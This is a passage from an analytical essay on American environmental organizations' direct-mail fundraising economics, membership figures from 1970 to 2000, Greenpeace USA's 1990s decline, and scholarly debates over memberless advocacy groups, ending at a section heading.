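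The danger was real for a time, because farm bureaus had sued over the government's reintroduction of wolves, and in December 1997 a federal judge ordered the animals' removal. He suspended his order during the appeal, and a higher court overturned it in January 2000. Meanwhile Yellowstone's wolves had increased from 14 in 1995 to about 160. Another Defenders letter invited readers to adopt Hope, a brown pup it said was born in the park. The park's chief of research, John Varley, said that no such pup had ever existed and that the park numbered its wolves rather than naming them.

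Donations to Defenders rose 28 percent in 1999, to a record $17.5 million. Charles Orasin, who designed the program, said that supporters saw the wolves much as they saw their own children.

### What a new member cost

Whether a program like this makes money depends mainly on its acquisition cost, which is what the organization spends to gain one new member, and its renewal rate, which is the share of members who pay again the following year.

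Suppose each letter costs $0.40 and 1 percent of the people who get one join. The group posts 100 letters for each new member, so the acquisition cost is $40. If dues are $25 a year and the magazine and renewal notices cost $8 a year per member, the group keeps $17 from each annual payment. With a renewal rate of 60 percent, the average recruit makes 2.5 payments (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/0.4). Lifetime net income is $17 × 2.5 = $42.50, so the group gains $2.50 per recruit after the acquisition cost.

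If the response rate falls to 0.8 percent, or two fewer replies per thousand letters, the acquisition cost rises to $50 and the gain becomes a loss of $7.50.

Even the small gain takes years. The group is still $23 behind after the first payment, and on average it does not recover its $40 until the sixth payment. Someone has to advance the money, which helps explain why so few of the citizen groups in Walker's survey had started on dues alone.

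With the same figures, a group of 500,000 members loses 200,000 a year and must post 20 million letters to replace them, at a cost of $8 million. Its members pay $12.5 million in dues. After the cost of the letters and $4 million for servicing members, the group has $500,000 left for lawyers and lobbyists, or $1 per member. But if one recruit in a hundred eventually gives an extra $1,000, the average gain per recruit rises from $2.50 to $12.50.

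Real figures for two groups are somewhat more favorable. The Wilderness Society spent $1.5 million on its 6.2 million letters, or about 24 cents each. The Sierra Club had to replace about 150,000 of its 600,000 members a year, which implies a renewal rate of 75 percent. In its internal documents, the response rate was as low as 1 percent and the average contribution was $18. With these figures and the assumed $8 for servicing, a member costs $24 to recruit and brings in $40 after servicing, for a gain of $16. With 60 percent renewal, the gain would be only $1.

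### Threats, shared donors and the news

Alarming news can multiply the profit from a mailing. If it doubles the response in the first example to 2 percent, the acquisition cost falls to $20 and the gain rises ninefold, from $2.50 to $22.50. An opponent whom readers already dislike can have the same effect. For the Sierra Club, one such opponent was James Watt, who became President Reagan's Secretary of the Interior in 1981 and favored development on public land. Bruce Hamilton, the club's conservation director, said mailing people at that time was "like highway robbery" and that the club added about 100,000 members.

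Threats and villains can fill the letters without anyone being cynical. Writers try many themes, the calmer ones do worse in tests, and the group mails the ones that do best. The political scientist Christopher Bosso went further and suggested that direct mailers look for the next crisis. Gillenkirk's account of sea otters and rain forests supports him. But groups also worked on subjects that drew a poor response by mail. The Sierra Club, for example, campaigned for the California desert, and Congress passed a law protecting it in 1994.

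Groups that rent and swap the same lists also write to the same people. Carl Pope, the Sierra Club's executive director, thought that about a third of donors chose a new organization every year. If so, the groups spent some of their recruiting money exchanging members with one another. Peter Brussard, a biologist who had led the Society for Conservation Biology, complained that he found six more appeals in his mailbox almost every day, and he stopped giving to nearly all the major groups. Ellen McPeake of Greenpeace said some people were so angry that they sent the appeal back in the reply envelope.

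Direct mail repeats Olson's free-rider problem among organizations. Each group keeps all the money its letters raise, but the irritation they cause reduces the response to every group's letters. A group that cut its mailings would bear the whole loss of income and get only a small part of the benefit. Dave Foreman, a former Sierra Club board member, said that any group that gave up "the direct mail treadmill" would lose.

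Because members leave so quickly, a group's total follows the news closely. If the group of 500,000 stopped recruiting for a year, it would end the year with 300,000 members. When alarming news leads more people to respond, recruiting pays better, so groups post more letters and gain still more members. When the news improves, fewer people respond, groups post fewer letters, and membership falls. The growth that Coley and Schachle found in the Sierra Club under Republican presidents fits this pattern.

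### Membership from 1970 to 2000

The table follows Kraft's *Influence of American NGOs on Environmental Decisions and Policies* (2001), which took these figures from Bosso. The Greenpeace USA figures come from The American Prospect (2001) and The Spokesman-Review's *Greenpeace To Close Offices, Reduce Staffing*.

| Group | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 113,000 | 181,000 | 630,000 | 555,000 |
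| National Audubon Society | 148,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 575,000 |
| National Parks Conservation Association | 45,000 | 31,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 54,000 | 45,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| National Wildlife Federation | 540,000 | 818,000 | 997,000 | 4 million |
| Environmental Defense Fund | 11,000 | 46,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | – | 40,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 |
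| Greenpeace USA | – | – | 1.2 million | 400,000 (1997) |

Kraft warns that these are only estimates, and groups defined "member" differently. The National Wildlife Federation's membership appears to quadruple in eight years because the 1998 figure includes people who belonged only through an affiliated organization, and the earlier figures exclude them. Sale's history gives the federation 5.6 million members in 1991, while Bosso and Guber, in *Maintaining Presence*, give 650,000 for 2004. Counts can differ widely even for the same group in the same year. For the Audubon Society in 1970, Sale gives 81,500, little more than half of Kraft's number.

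The growth is too large to be a counting error. Excluding the National Wildlife Federation and Greenpeace, the groups in the table had about 370,000 members in 1970, 740,000 in 1980 and 2 million in 1990. These totals count a person once for each group they joined. Growth was uneven in the 1970s, when the Wilderness Society and the parks association both shrank. In the 1980s, every group with figures for both 1980 and 1990 grew, and the Wilderness Society increased nearly eightfold. Robert Putnam later argued that the growth over these two decades added donors rather than participants.

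Watt can account for only part of the boom, though he gets much of the credit for it. He resigned in 1983, and the 100,000 members whom Hamilton attributed to the Watt mailings were less than a quarter of the Sierra Club's gain over the decade. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 and the twentieth Earth Day in 1990 kept the environment in the news years after he left office.

Several of the biggest groups shrank after 1990. The Wilderness Society went from 404,000 members in 1990 to 300,000 in 1993, High Country News reported, citing The Economist. The table gives the same figure for 1990 and 1998, so the group must have recovered its losses by 1998. The Sierra Club had dropped from 630,000 members to 500,000 by early 1995, according to Animal People's *MONEY TALK* (1995). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nation's Green Advocates See Their Groups on Critical List* reported that the club planned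 to cut its 1995 spending by nearly $4 million, about 10 percent.

The Center for the Study of American Business, a research institute in St. Louis, blamed the groups' leaders. *Environmental Groups Suffer Fate Of Big Business* (Shanoff, 1995) reports that the center's researchers studied the finances of five groups and concluded that four had expanded into too many causes while competing for a limited pool of donors. The fifth, the Nature Conservancy, only bought and sold land, and had not lost members or revenue. NRDC's executive director called the report a political document and pointed out that the center's head had chaired Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. A Wilderness Society spokesman blamed the recession and the election of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, which had made some people feel less need to give. But a director at the Audubon Society accepted much of the criticism, and the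 society gave copies of the report to its senior staff.

The recession and the friendlier White House cannot fully explain the decline, because they affected every group and some grew anyway. By 1998 EDF and NRDC both had well over their 1990 membership, and the Nature Conservancy had 1.2 million members. Its donors could see what their money had bought, regardless of who was president. Some organizations did lose members, but combined membership excluding the National Wildlife Federation and Greenpeace was about 2.7 million in 1998, a third higher than in 1990.

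### Greenpeace USA and the canvass

Greenpeace began in Vancouver in 1971, when activists sailed toward a nuclear test site in the Aleutian Islands. In the United States it first raised money by canvassing, or sending people door to door to ask for contributions. Canvassers talk to people where they live, and John Judis, writing in The American Prospect soon after Greenpeace's 1997 cuts, described canvassing as a way to build a local base as well as raise money. But someone who gives $20 at the door may never do anything else for the group.

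Canvassing costs are mostly wages rather than paper and postage. Greenpeace long paid its canvassers commissions, so an evening with few donations cost the canvasser more than the organization. In the 1990s it switched to the minimum wage plus bonuses and took on the risk of such evenings, and the canvass barely broke even.

By the 1980s Greenpeace was also recruiting by post. One famous appeal showed a white baby seal over the words "Kiss This Baby Good-bye," and inside was a photograph of Norwegian sealers clubbing pups. In 1985 French agents sank Greenpeace's ship, the Rainbow Warrior, killing a photographer, and the group's membership and income rose sharply. At the end of 1990 Greenpeace USA had 1.2 million members and a budget of $45 million, about half of which went to Greenpeace International.

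Greenpeace's membership fell from 1.2 million to 800,000 in 1991. The group had opposed the Gulf War, and even the dispatch of American troops to Saudi Arabia in August 1990. Its spokeswoman, Deborah Rephan, said thousands of members had left over this position, but she did not say how many thousands. Those departures may not explain most of the decline. If 60 percent of members renew each year, a group of 1.2 million loses 480,000 annually. Greenpeace could have shrunk to 800,000 simply because it recruited 80,000 people that year instead of the 480,000 needed to replace them.

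Greenpeace's leaders and the press also blamed Clinton's election, but half of the decline to 400,000 came before he won in November 1992. His election may have made recovery harder. According to Judis, Greenpeace had also gone out of fashion with its wealthy liberal supporters, and the public had tired of its stunts.

The sources disagree about the size of the decline, but all describe a steep fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Is Ecology a Luxury We Can't Afford?* gives a peak of 2.5 million in 1990 and a loss of 1 million by 1994. Animal People gives a peak of 4.8 million, which is probably a worldwide figure. The higher American count may include people who gave once and did not renew.

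Barbara Dudley, who became director in 1993, tried to build a smaller Greenpeace around local organizing. She believed half a million Americans would support it. In Convent, Louisiana, Greenpeace organized residents against a planned plastics factory and helped win an EPA order that stopped construction. It also worked with New England fishermen against industrial trawlers. These campaigns did not attract the affluent people who answered Greenpeace's letters, and membership kept falling. Her program did not cause the decline, which started before she arrived, but it did not replace the lost income either.

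In the summer of 1997 the board forced Dudley out. It cut the staff from 400 to 65, closed the field offices, ended the canvass and reduced the budget from $29 million to $21 million. Greenpeace would now concentrate on climate change and logging, which Judis thought would appeal more to people who gave by post.

Ordinary members had no say in any of this. Greenpeace USA had only 172 voting members, all selected staff and volunteers, according to High Country News. With some 400,000 people paying, that was about one voter for every 2,300 supporters. The voting members called for a vote on the cuts.

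The smaller organization could still put pressure on companies. Two years after the closures, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported recent successes that included promises by IKEA and Home Depot to stop buying wood from old-growth forests. Membership did not recover, and Bosso and Guber put it at 250,000 in 2004.

### The Sacramento Bee's investigation

Tom Knudson's article on fundraising appeared in the Bee on April 23, 2001, as the second of five parts. Many later accounts rely on copies of it, including one on a blog and one in the Congressional Record of April 17, 2002. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska entered the article into the Record while arguing for oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. In his speech, he wrongly attributed to the Sierra Club a claim about extinctions that Knudson had quoted from the Rainforest Alliance.

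Knudson reported, using figures supplied by the major groups, that they mailed more than 160 million appeals in 2000. Often only one or two percent of recipients responded. Stevens broke the total down by group, with 35 million pieces from the Nature Conservancy, 19 million from the World Wildlife Fund and 10.5 million from the Sierra Club. The Sierra Club figure is at least plausible, because the club would have needed a response rate of about 1.4 percent to replace 150,000 members with that many letters.

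Charity watchdogs recommended that groups put at least 60 percent of their spending into programs, but six national environmental groups fell short because they spent so much on fundraising and overhead. One watchdog, the American Institute of Philanthropy, calculated that fundraising took 42 percent of contributions at the Sierra Club and 10 percent at the Nature Conservancy. Carl Pope, the Sierra Club's executive director, called the comparison unfair, saying that gifts to the club were much smaller on average and, unlike gifts to the Conservancy, were not tax-deductible.

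He had a point. Small dues and high turnover can produce a high ratio even when a group wastes nothing. The imaginary group of 500,000 members spends $8 million of its $12.5 million in dues, or 64 percent, on recruitment. The Nature Conservancy, which sent the most mail of any group on Stevens's list, had a low ratio because it also attracted large gifts. But even with a good reason for the imaginary group's ratio, $16 of each member's $25 still goes to recruitment.

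Some groups reported much lower fundraising costs by counting part of each letter as public education, a practice known as joint cost accounting. The Wilderness Society counted the lines in its appeal, judged 87 percent of them educational, and moved $1.3 million of its $1.5 million mailing bill out of fundraising. One line it counted as educational was "Our staff is a tireless watchdog." The society's spokesman, Ben Beach, said the society was "just living within the rules." Defenders of Wildlife reported spending 19 percent of its money on fundraising and management, but without this method the figure was more than half.

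Orasin replied that the Defenders letters were full of facts and that the watchdog did not understand how a nonprofit grows. Richard Larkin, an accountant who had helped draft the rules, read samples from the wolf letter and called them "basically pure fund raising." The Sierra Club and the Nature Conservancy counted all their mail as fundraising, so a donor comparing annual reports could have thought they spent extravagantly on it when they were only reporting it more candidly.

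Knudson also found inaccurate letters. NRDC had told readers that pumps at a proposed salt plant in Baja California would endanger newborn gray whales by changing the salinity of their lagoon. Clinton Winant, an oceanographer who had worked on the project's environmental assessment, said there was no evidence for this. Joel Reynolds, a senior NRDC attorney, answered that the group would not risk its credibility by sending deliberately inaccurate mail, and that a memo by the whale specialist Bruce Mate had influenced its position. Mate said the memo was a rough first draft. By then Mexico's president had canceled the plant, though he complained of the campaign's "false arguments."

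Ed Marston (2001), the publisher of High Country News, wrote that many environmentalists thought the series unfair. They argued that with species vanishing and the oceans warming, they had to sound the alarm as loudly as they could. Marston defended professional staffs and decent salaries, but he wanted the letters to be less angry and to ask for help with alternatives to lawsuits. A group that took his advice while others did not would have risked losing money on recruitment. On the illustrative figures, if its calmer letter drew eight replies per thousand instead of the angry one's ten, it would lose $7.50 on every member it recruited.

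## The argument that members had lost their role, 1990 to 2005

By 1990 the big environmental groups had more members than ever, and critics began to ask what those members did. Over the next fifteen years the political scientists Theda Skocpol and Robert Putnam argued that recruiting by mail had removed much of membership's democratic value. Activists of color complained that the groups ignored their communities, and the journalist Mark Dowie thought the groups had failed because they compromised too much. Other scholars replied that professional staff had preserved environmental protection under hostile governments, and that most donors were happy to leave the work to them.

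### Members who never meet

In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam (1995) argued that Americans were withdrawing from community life. The growth of groups like the Sierra Club was an obvious objection. He answered that these were a new kind of group, "tertiary associations," in which belonging, for most members, means paying dues and perhaps reading a newsletter. He compared two Sierra Club members to two Red Sox fans, who root for the same team without knowing of each other. In his book of the same title (2000), he treated membership in such groups as a fundraising device.

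Putnam was concerned with social capital, by which he meant the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate. People learn whom they can rely on by meeting regularly, and those who only share a mailing list don't get to know one another this way.

Putnam's best evidence of a general decline came from the Roper Organization, which asked about 1,000 Americans nearly every month whether they had done any of twelve civic activities in the past year. In his 1999 lecture *Civic Disengagement in Contemporary America*, he reported that activities a person can do alone, such as signing a petition, fell by 10 to 15 percent between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Activities that need other people, such as public meetings, fell by 40 to 50 percent. He suggested that everyone had cut back a little and that these small reductions multiplied when an activity needed several people. If five people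 each become 10 percent less likely to turn up, the chance that all five come falls by 41 percent.

These figures describe Americans in general and do not show that environmental groups replaced meetings with mail. The book also has some figures on the groups themselves, which are repeated in a post titled *Bowling Alone* on Million Trees, a San Francisco Bay Area blog at odds with the Sierra Club over tree felling. Only 8 percent of EDF contributors called themselves active in the group, and in a 1989 survey only 13 percent of Sierra Club members had ever been to a club meeting.

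The Sierra Club had about 565,000 members in 1990, so the 13 percent who had been to at least one meeting numbered some 73,000. That is nearly five times the club's entire membership in 1960, which Skocpol puts at 15,000. The number of involved people had probably grown, even though the typical member had become less involved. *Counting Our Social Capital* similarly argues against Putnam's pessimism that, over half a century, the Elks and the Boy Scouts had become less active but the Sierra Club had become much more active.

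Sierra Club activists liked to apply Putnam's argument to other groups, although he had used their club as his example. In Sierra Club's *Bowling Alone* (2013), one of the club's chapters called Greenpeace, the National Wildlife Federation and the Wilderness Society checkbook organizations and presented the Sierra Club as a hands-on alternative.

### Skocpol on causes and consequences

Skocpol made her case in "Associations Without Members," a 1999 essay in *The American Prospect*, and developed it in *Diminished Democracy* (2003). She worried about power rather than trust between neighbors, which was Putnam's concern. In the book she wrote that America was "still a nation of organizers but much less a nation of joiners."

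She gave several causes. Most of the old federations had kept the sexes and races apart, and younger Americans no longer wanted to join them. The Vietnam War broke the habit of joining veterans' and fraternal groups after military service. Educated wives, many of them former teachers, had run much of local civic life, and far more such women now had paid jobs. As the federal government took on more work, activists shifted their efforts to Washington, where they needed lawyers and lobbyists. The professional class had also grown. A lawyer who might once have spent years rising through a lodge could now take a senior staff job at an advocacy group, or donate to one.

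Money made mailing-list groups possible. In the nineteenth century, Frances Willard traveled the country recruiting organizers for the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. When John Gardner founded Common Cause, a lobby for government reform, in the early 1970s, he collected gifts from wealthy friends and bought mailing lists. Once groups could recruit by mail, their executives had little reason to want chapters. Skocpol quotes two scholars of direct mail, Kenneth Godwin and Robert Cameron Mitchell, who observed that members recruited by mail "contribute without 'meddling.'"

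She thought the country had lost, among other things, a training ground for leaders. In a second American Prospect article, in 2004, she estimated that 3 to 5 percent of American adults were serving as leaders in the 20 largest federations in 1955. A federation with 16,000 chapters, each needing a dozen officers and committee heads, had 192,000 posts to fill, and many went to people without much schooling. They learned to run meetings, keep accounts and argue in public.

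Environmental groups had not offered training on that scale since the 1920s, if ever. If each local unit had a dozen leadership posts, the Izaak Walton League's 3,000 chapters would have needed 36,000 leaders in 1928. The Sierra Club and the National Audubon Society together would have needed about 10,500 in the 1990s, more than they had needed in the 1950s. Most of the lost posts therefore disappeared as the League declined, before direct mail arrived.

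Skocpol acknowledged that the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society were counterexamples to the general trend because they still had chapters, though her own figures suggest they were weak counterexamples.

| Association | Members | Local units | Members per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Federation of Women's Clubs, 1955 | 826,000 | 15,168 | 54 |
| National Audubon Society, 1958 | 30,000 | 330 | 91 |
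| National Audubon Society, 1990s | 600,000 | just over 500 | about 1,200 |
| Sierra Club, 1990 | 565,000 | 378 | 1,495 |

Members of a women's club of 54 could meet in one room and notice who was missing, but a Sierra Club group of 1,495 was too large for either. Most of the group's members had probably joined the national organization and become local members because of their address.

Skocpol compared the GI Bill of 1944 with President Clinton's health insurance plan of 1993 and 1994 to show that the change affected policy. University presidents and New Deal officials at first favored a stingy and complicated program for veterans. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted a generous one, and thousands of its local posts lobbied until even conservative members of Congress voted for it. In the 1990s most Americans wanted wider health coverage, but no comparable federation campaigned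 for it. Advocacy groups failed to rally the public, and business lobbies blocked the plan.

The comparison is suggestive but doesn't prove much, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. Few people would openly oppose benefits for soldiers in wartime, while insurers had a lot to lose in 1994. The Legion also stood to gain, since the 16 million people serving in the war might join it afterward. An environmental federation seldom has anything so valuable to win for its own members.

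### How the groups decided what members wanted

Few members took part even in groups that held elections. John Judis wrote in a 1992 article in The American Prospect that 1 to 5 percent of the members of groups such as Common Cause and the National Organization for Women were activists who worked in chapters and went to conventions. About 25 percent returned ballots and opinion surveys, and the remaining 70 percent or so just sent money. At the Audubon Society, he wrote, the staff and board controlled board nominations and decided what members learned about the candidates.

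An active minority can also lead a group away from the rest of its members. In 1982 Common Cause's activists joined with some of its staff to turn the group toward stopping the MX nuclear missile. Its own polls showed that members cared less about the missile than about the group's traditional work on government reform. Giving active members more say may therefore reduce the influence of the rest.

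*Voices and Echoes for the Environment* (1999), by the political scientist Ronald Shaiko, examined how leaders and members of environmental groups communicated. Members got magazines, appeals and requests to write to Congress, and had fewer ways of telling the leaders what they thought. This makes a large number of letters to Congress hard to interpret. If the staff choose the bill, explain why it matters and suggest the wording, the number of letters partly reflects how well the staff did their job.

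Grant Jordan and William Maloney went further in *The Protest Business?* (1997), a study of the British branches of Friends of the Earth and Amnesty International. They argued that campaign groups create part of the demand for membership by identifying likely members and tailoring their appeals to them. If 1 percent of people who get a letter join, a group that mails 10 million letters gains 100,000 members, and one that mails 20 million to equally good lists gains 200,000, even though the public is no more concerned. Rising membership is therefore weak evidence of rising concern unless one also knows how much the group mailed.

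Demand still has limits, since several groups shrank after 1990 even though they kept mailing heavily. Jordan and Maloney's argument better explains why one group outgrows another than why millions of people were willing to pay for environmental causes.

### Complaints from inside the movement

On March 16, 1990, the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wrote to ten national organizations known as the Group of Ten. They included the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, EDF and NRDC. They were not quite the ten largest, since they included the much smaller Izaak Walton League but not Greenpeace or the Nature Conservancy. About a hundred ministers, union activists, scholars and tribal and community leaders signed the letter.

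The signers accused the ten of claiming to speak for people of color while working against them. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, for instance, had backed a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land. Other conservationists were trying to keep a Chicano sheep-grazing project out of state wildlife areas in one of the poorest parts of the country. The signers named corporate donors such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and said no group accountable to such companies could represent communities that lived with their pollution. They gave the ten 60 days to stop operating in communities of color, and told them to stay out until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff.

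Judis describes a case that bears on the complaint about donors. Dean Buntrock, who ran Waste Management, joined the National Wildlife Federation's board. In 1989 he got the federation's president, Jay Hair, to arrange a meeting with William Reilly, the head of the EPA. Afterward Reilly announced that he would challenge Southern states' attempts to restrict hazardous waste disposal. Despite its connection to Buntrock, the federation later signed a letter protesting the decision. Reilly said he was surprised, because Hair had hosted the breakfast where Buntrock lobbied for it.

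Michael Fischer, then the Sierra Club's executive director, told High Country News that he reacted to the letter with "irritation and resentment," but he then found it useful. He had been trying to persuade his board to give grants to communities of color that were fighting toxic dumps, and one board member protested that he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization." In 1992 Fischer called for a "friendly takeover" of the club by people of color. The club started an environmental justice program that year. Two decades later the program had 12 organizers and a budget of about $1 million, but the club's membership was still mostly white.

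Four of the ten groups that received the letter had chapters or local affiliates, and the organizers in Albuquerque sent copies to 18 Sierra Club chapters. Chapters had not made these groups any more open to the signers' concerns. Giving existing members more power might have slowed the changes that Fischer wanted. He was a paid professional, and Sierra Club members had elected the board that resisted him.

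Michael Leon Guerrero, who worked for the Albuquerque group at the time, later objected to the usual account of the letter as a request to join the environmental movement. In *Letter of intent*, he wrote that the signers were inviting environmentalists into a wider struggle for economic and social justice. The hiring demand shows that they also wanted places inside the organizations, but new hires alone would not have met their complaint about the Acoma land.

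*Losing Ground* (1995), by the journalist Mark Dowie, attacked the same organizations as ineffective and argued that compromise had brought a powerful movement close to irrelevance. *The Fourth Wave*, an article based on the book, measured the movement against the goals of its own laws, such as restoring clean air and water, and found it nowhere near meeting them after 25 years. Environmental groups had celebrated Clinton's election and sent many of their staff into his government, but bills on mining, grazing, pesticides and endangered species then died in committee. Dowie put his hope in a "fourth wave" of angry local groups led by people like Lois Gibbs, who had fought for families living beside a chemical dump at Love Canal, New York.

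The movement's failure to meet ambitious goals does not show that chapters would have met them, and Dowie conceded that matters would have been worse without the movement. The local groups he admired also struggled to coordinate, which the old federations had done well. Nearly 1,000 groups, 175 of them in Oregon, had formed to protect nearby stands of old trees, and he reported that they squabbled over tactics, goals and money when they met to plan a national strategy. The local groups also had little money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy cites an estimate by Bosso that about 25 national organizations received some 70 percent of the movement's revenue.

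### Six alleged weaknesses

The critics wanted different things, but together they alleged six weaknesses in groups that depend on staff, mail and grants. Each allegation may be wrong, or may be true of some groups and not others.

1. Members have no voice. The staff and board make the decisions, and a checkbook member has no meeting at which to object and often no vote. Where members can vote, few do. In a Bay Area Sierra Club chapter that claimed 10,000 members, the most successful candidate in an election around 2011 got 327 votes, according to Million Trees. The charge would fail for a group whose members had removed leaders or reversed a policy against the staff's wishes.

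2. The agenda follows what raises money. Groups mail the themes that do best in tests, and then need programs to match the letters. Judis noticed that none of the big direct-mail groups put much effort into city rebuilding, union rights or pollution in working-class neighborhoods. Heavy spending on subjects that had failed in the mail would count against this, as the Sierra Club's desert campaign does.

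3. The group depends on patrons. Patrons may tame a group, or channel their money to groups that already agree with them. A group that openly opposed its largest patron and kept its staff would be evidence against dependence. So would a budget in which no single gift mattered much.

4. Nobody is trained in civic leadership. A chapter needs a treasurer and someone to chair the meeting, and a mailing list does not. To refute this, one would have to find that checkbook members go on to lead other organizations as often as chapter members who started out with similar education and experience. Otherwise chapters may only be attracting people who were going to lead something anyway.

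5. Presence in electoral districts is thin. Members of Congress pay most attention to people who can vote them out. EDF's 200,000 members in 1990 came to about 460 for each of the 435 House districts, and if 8 percent were active, that left 37. The real distribution was surely less even. The charge loses its force if groups without chapters can still produce constituents in the districts that decide a vote, or if legislators respond just as well to experts and advertising.

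6. The social base is narrow. People who give by post tend to be white, well-off and middle-aged, and the groups take up what such people care about. If chapter-based groups turn out to be just as narrow, the cause lies somewhere other than the mail. The Albuquerque letter suggests that they were.

Judis thought the great advantage of direct mail was that it freed a group from depending on foundations, companies and rich individuals. Common Cause could never have funded its campaign finance work with money from these donors, because most of them opposed it. But a group that relies on direct mail instead has to work on issues that will attract donations by mail.

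### The case for professional staff

Bosso's *Environment, Inc.* (2005) examined some thirty national organizations and concluded that environmental policy could not have succeeded unless they had become professional. Among their opponents, the number of registered business lobbyists rose from 175 in 1971 to 2,445 in 1982, by Judis's count, and Ronald Reagan had become president. According to Bosso and Guber, these changes forced most environmental groups to open or enlarge offices in Washington, even though many local activists disliked it. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, the groups spent much of their time blocking attempts to repeal existing laws or slip exemptions into spending bills. Volunteer chapters were badly placed to notice these exemptions, which could be added overnight.

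This argument supports having lawyers and lobbyists more strongly than it supports doing without chapters. Bosso studied organizations that had survived, so his evidence cannot show whether professional groups outlived other kinds. The Izaak Walton League, which had chapters, also survived and had 45,000 members in 2004. In the same years, the opposition was also organizing outside Washington, and property-rights groups were winning state and local elections. Fischer said in 1990 that the Sierra Club would have to follow them to the statehouses, because the states would carry out much of the new Clean Air Act. Bosso and Guber accept Putnam's larger point that the movement had become a "defensive light air force" without infantry.

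The political scientist Jeffrey Berry tried to measure whether citizen groups had any influence in Washington. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Birkenstocks in Gucci Gulch*, he took the bills that Congress considered in 1963, 1979 and 1991 and read every article about them in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Congressional Quarterly. He counted how often each organization appeared and looked at who testified in congressional hearings. Citizen groups made up a small share of Washington's lobbies but a far larger share of the news coverage and testimony. Berry (2000) concluded in *The New Liberalism* that liberalism was thriving in a new form, concerned more with the environment, consumers and civil rights than with wages.

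News coverage doesn't necessarily change laws, but Berry also found that citizen groups were increasingly beating business in legislative fights. This is hard to reconcile with Dowie's account of near irrelevance, though Dowie was writing about the years just after Berry's last set of bills. Berry largely agreed with the critics that the groups had a narrow social base. He accepted that liberal citizen groups spoke for the ideals of well-off people, and Skocpol points to his finding that their gains had crowded out unions and other advocates for blue-collar workers.

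His counts don't explain why reporters and committees listened to these groups. *Institutionalized Pluralism*, a later study of 1,710 organizations, argues that a group becomes prominent when people in Washington take it for granted as the spokesman for some part of the public. If so, a long membership list may help a group get attention in Washington even if its members never attend a meeting.

In *The Varieties of Civic Experience*, the sociologist Michael Schudson (2006) thought Putnam and Skocpol were judging the present by the standards of an earlier era. They seemed to believe, he wrote, that civic engagement "should hurt," so a check to the Sierra Club did not count. He pointed out that lawsuits had enlarged people's rights and that about 18 million Americans worked in nonprofit human services. Nobody wants volunteers to take schools back from professional teachers, but he allowed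 that politics might be a special case. A parent can see whether a child has learned to read, while someone who pays for lobbying on the Clean Air Act can hardly tell whether it did any good.

### Delegation and exit

Many donors do not want a bigger role. Jordan and Maloney found that members of the British groups were mostly content with cheap, occasional involvement. Someone with a job and children may reasonably prefer paying $25 a year for a lawyer who understands pesticide law to spending two evenings a month on a committee. On this view, attendance at Sierra Club meetings was low mainly because members were busy or satisfied, not because anyone shut them out.

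A donor who delegates can still leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the two ways people respond to an organization that disappoints them. They can quit, as a customer switches brands, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, voting or organizing, which he called voice. Judis thought passive members influenced a group mainly by raising, cutting or stopping their donations. This can discipline a group harshly, as it did Greenpeace in the 1990s.

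Quitting is also a vague signal. The imaginary group of 500,000 members loses 200,000 in an ordinary year. If another 5,000 quit in protest at some policy, its renewal rate falls from 60 to 59 percent, and staff could easily blame the drop on a dull magazine or a quiet year for news. At $40 per recruit, replacing the protesters costs $200,000, less than 2 percent of the group's dues, and the new members may never have heard of the dispute.

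Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would have complained most effectively. In the Bay Area, 64 people who identified themselves as Sierra Club members wrote to the National Park Service against restrictions on dogs that the club supported. Candidates had won seats in the local leadership with as few as 59 votes. If the dog owners had quit, the lost dues would hardly have affected the club, but by staying and voting together they could have elected one of their own. EDF's founders had no members to answer to in 1967, and in an advocacy group like that, only the patrons can use exit. When a large patron leaves, the group loses a good part of its budget, and the staff usually know why.

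## Testing the argument with data, 2000 to 2014

The critics of the 1990s argued mostly from examples. Skocpol used the Children's Defense Fund as her model of an association without members and the American Legion as her model of a federation. A few examples can't show whether memberless groups were becoming more common, or whether chapters did as much good as the critics thought. Over the next two decades, researchers counted organizations, surveyed the people who ran them and ran experiments. They found little sign that memberless groups were pushing out groups with members, and that even in an organization with hundreds of local groups, very few members were active.

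### Whether memberless groups took over

Skocpol's figures for the growth of advocacy came from the Encyclopedia of Associations, a commercial directory of national organizations. In her American Prospect essay she noted that it listed about 6,500 associations in 1958 and almost 23,000 in 1990. Those totals don't reveal how many of the newcomers had members. Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers?*, used the same directory to find out. (Edward Walker is not the Jack Walker who surveyed interest groups in 1980. John McCarthy is the sociologist who, with Mayer Zald, first described professional movement organizations.)

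They followed all 4,832 organizations listed in the directory's public affairs section, where most campaigning groups appear, through the editions of 1968 to 2003. They classed an organization as memberless if its entry mentioned no members and contained a word such as "institute", "center" or "fund".

Between 1968 and 1998, the number of organizations in the section rose from 779 to a peak of 2,799, but groups with members always made up between 59 and 69 percent of the total. Memberless groups had their largest share in 1968, before the boom in advocacy. Fewer than 2 percent of groups switched from having individual members to having none, and about as many switched the other way.

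The editors' choices probably don't explain the flat trend, because by 1973 they were explicitly looking for memberless groups, which should have raised the memberless share. The directory covers small groups less well. When researchers compared it with the government's register of labor unions, they found that it listed 95 percent of unions with more than 10,000 members but only 76 percent of all unions.

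However, the record starts late. Skocpol was comparing the 1990s with the 1950s, and by 1968 memberless groups already made up about two-fifths of the section. If the change came between 1955 and 1968, these editions would not show it. A count also gives a small institute the same weight as a federation with a million members, so it would not show the decline of big federations, which was a large part of Skocpol's complaint. The median budget of the memberless groups was about $319,000, compared with $100,000 for groups that had only individual members.

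### Whether they crowded out groups with members

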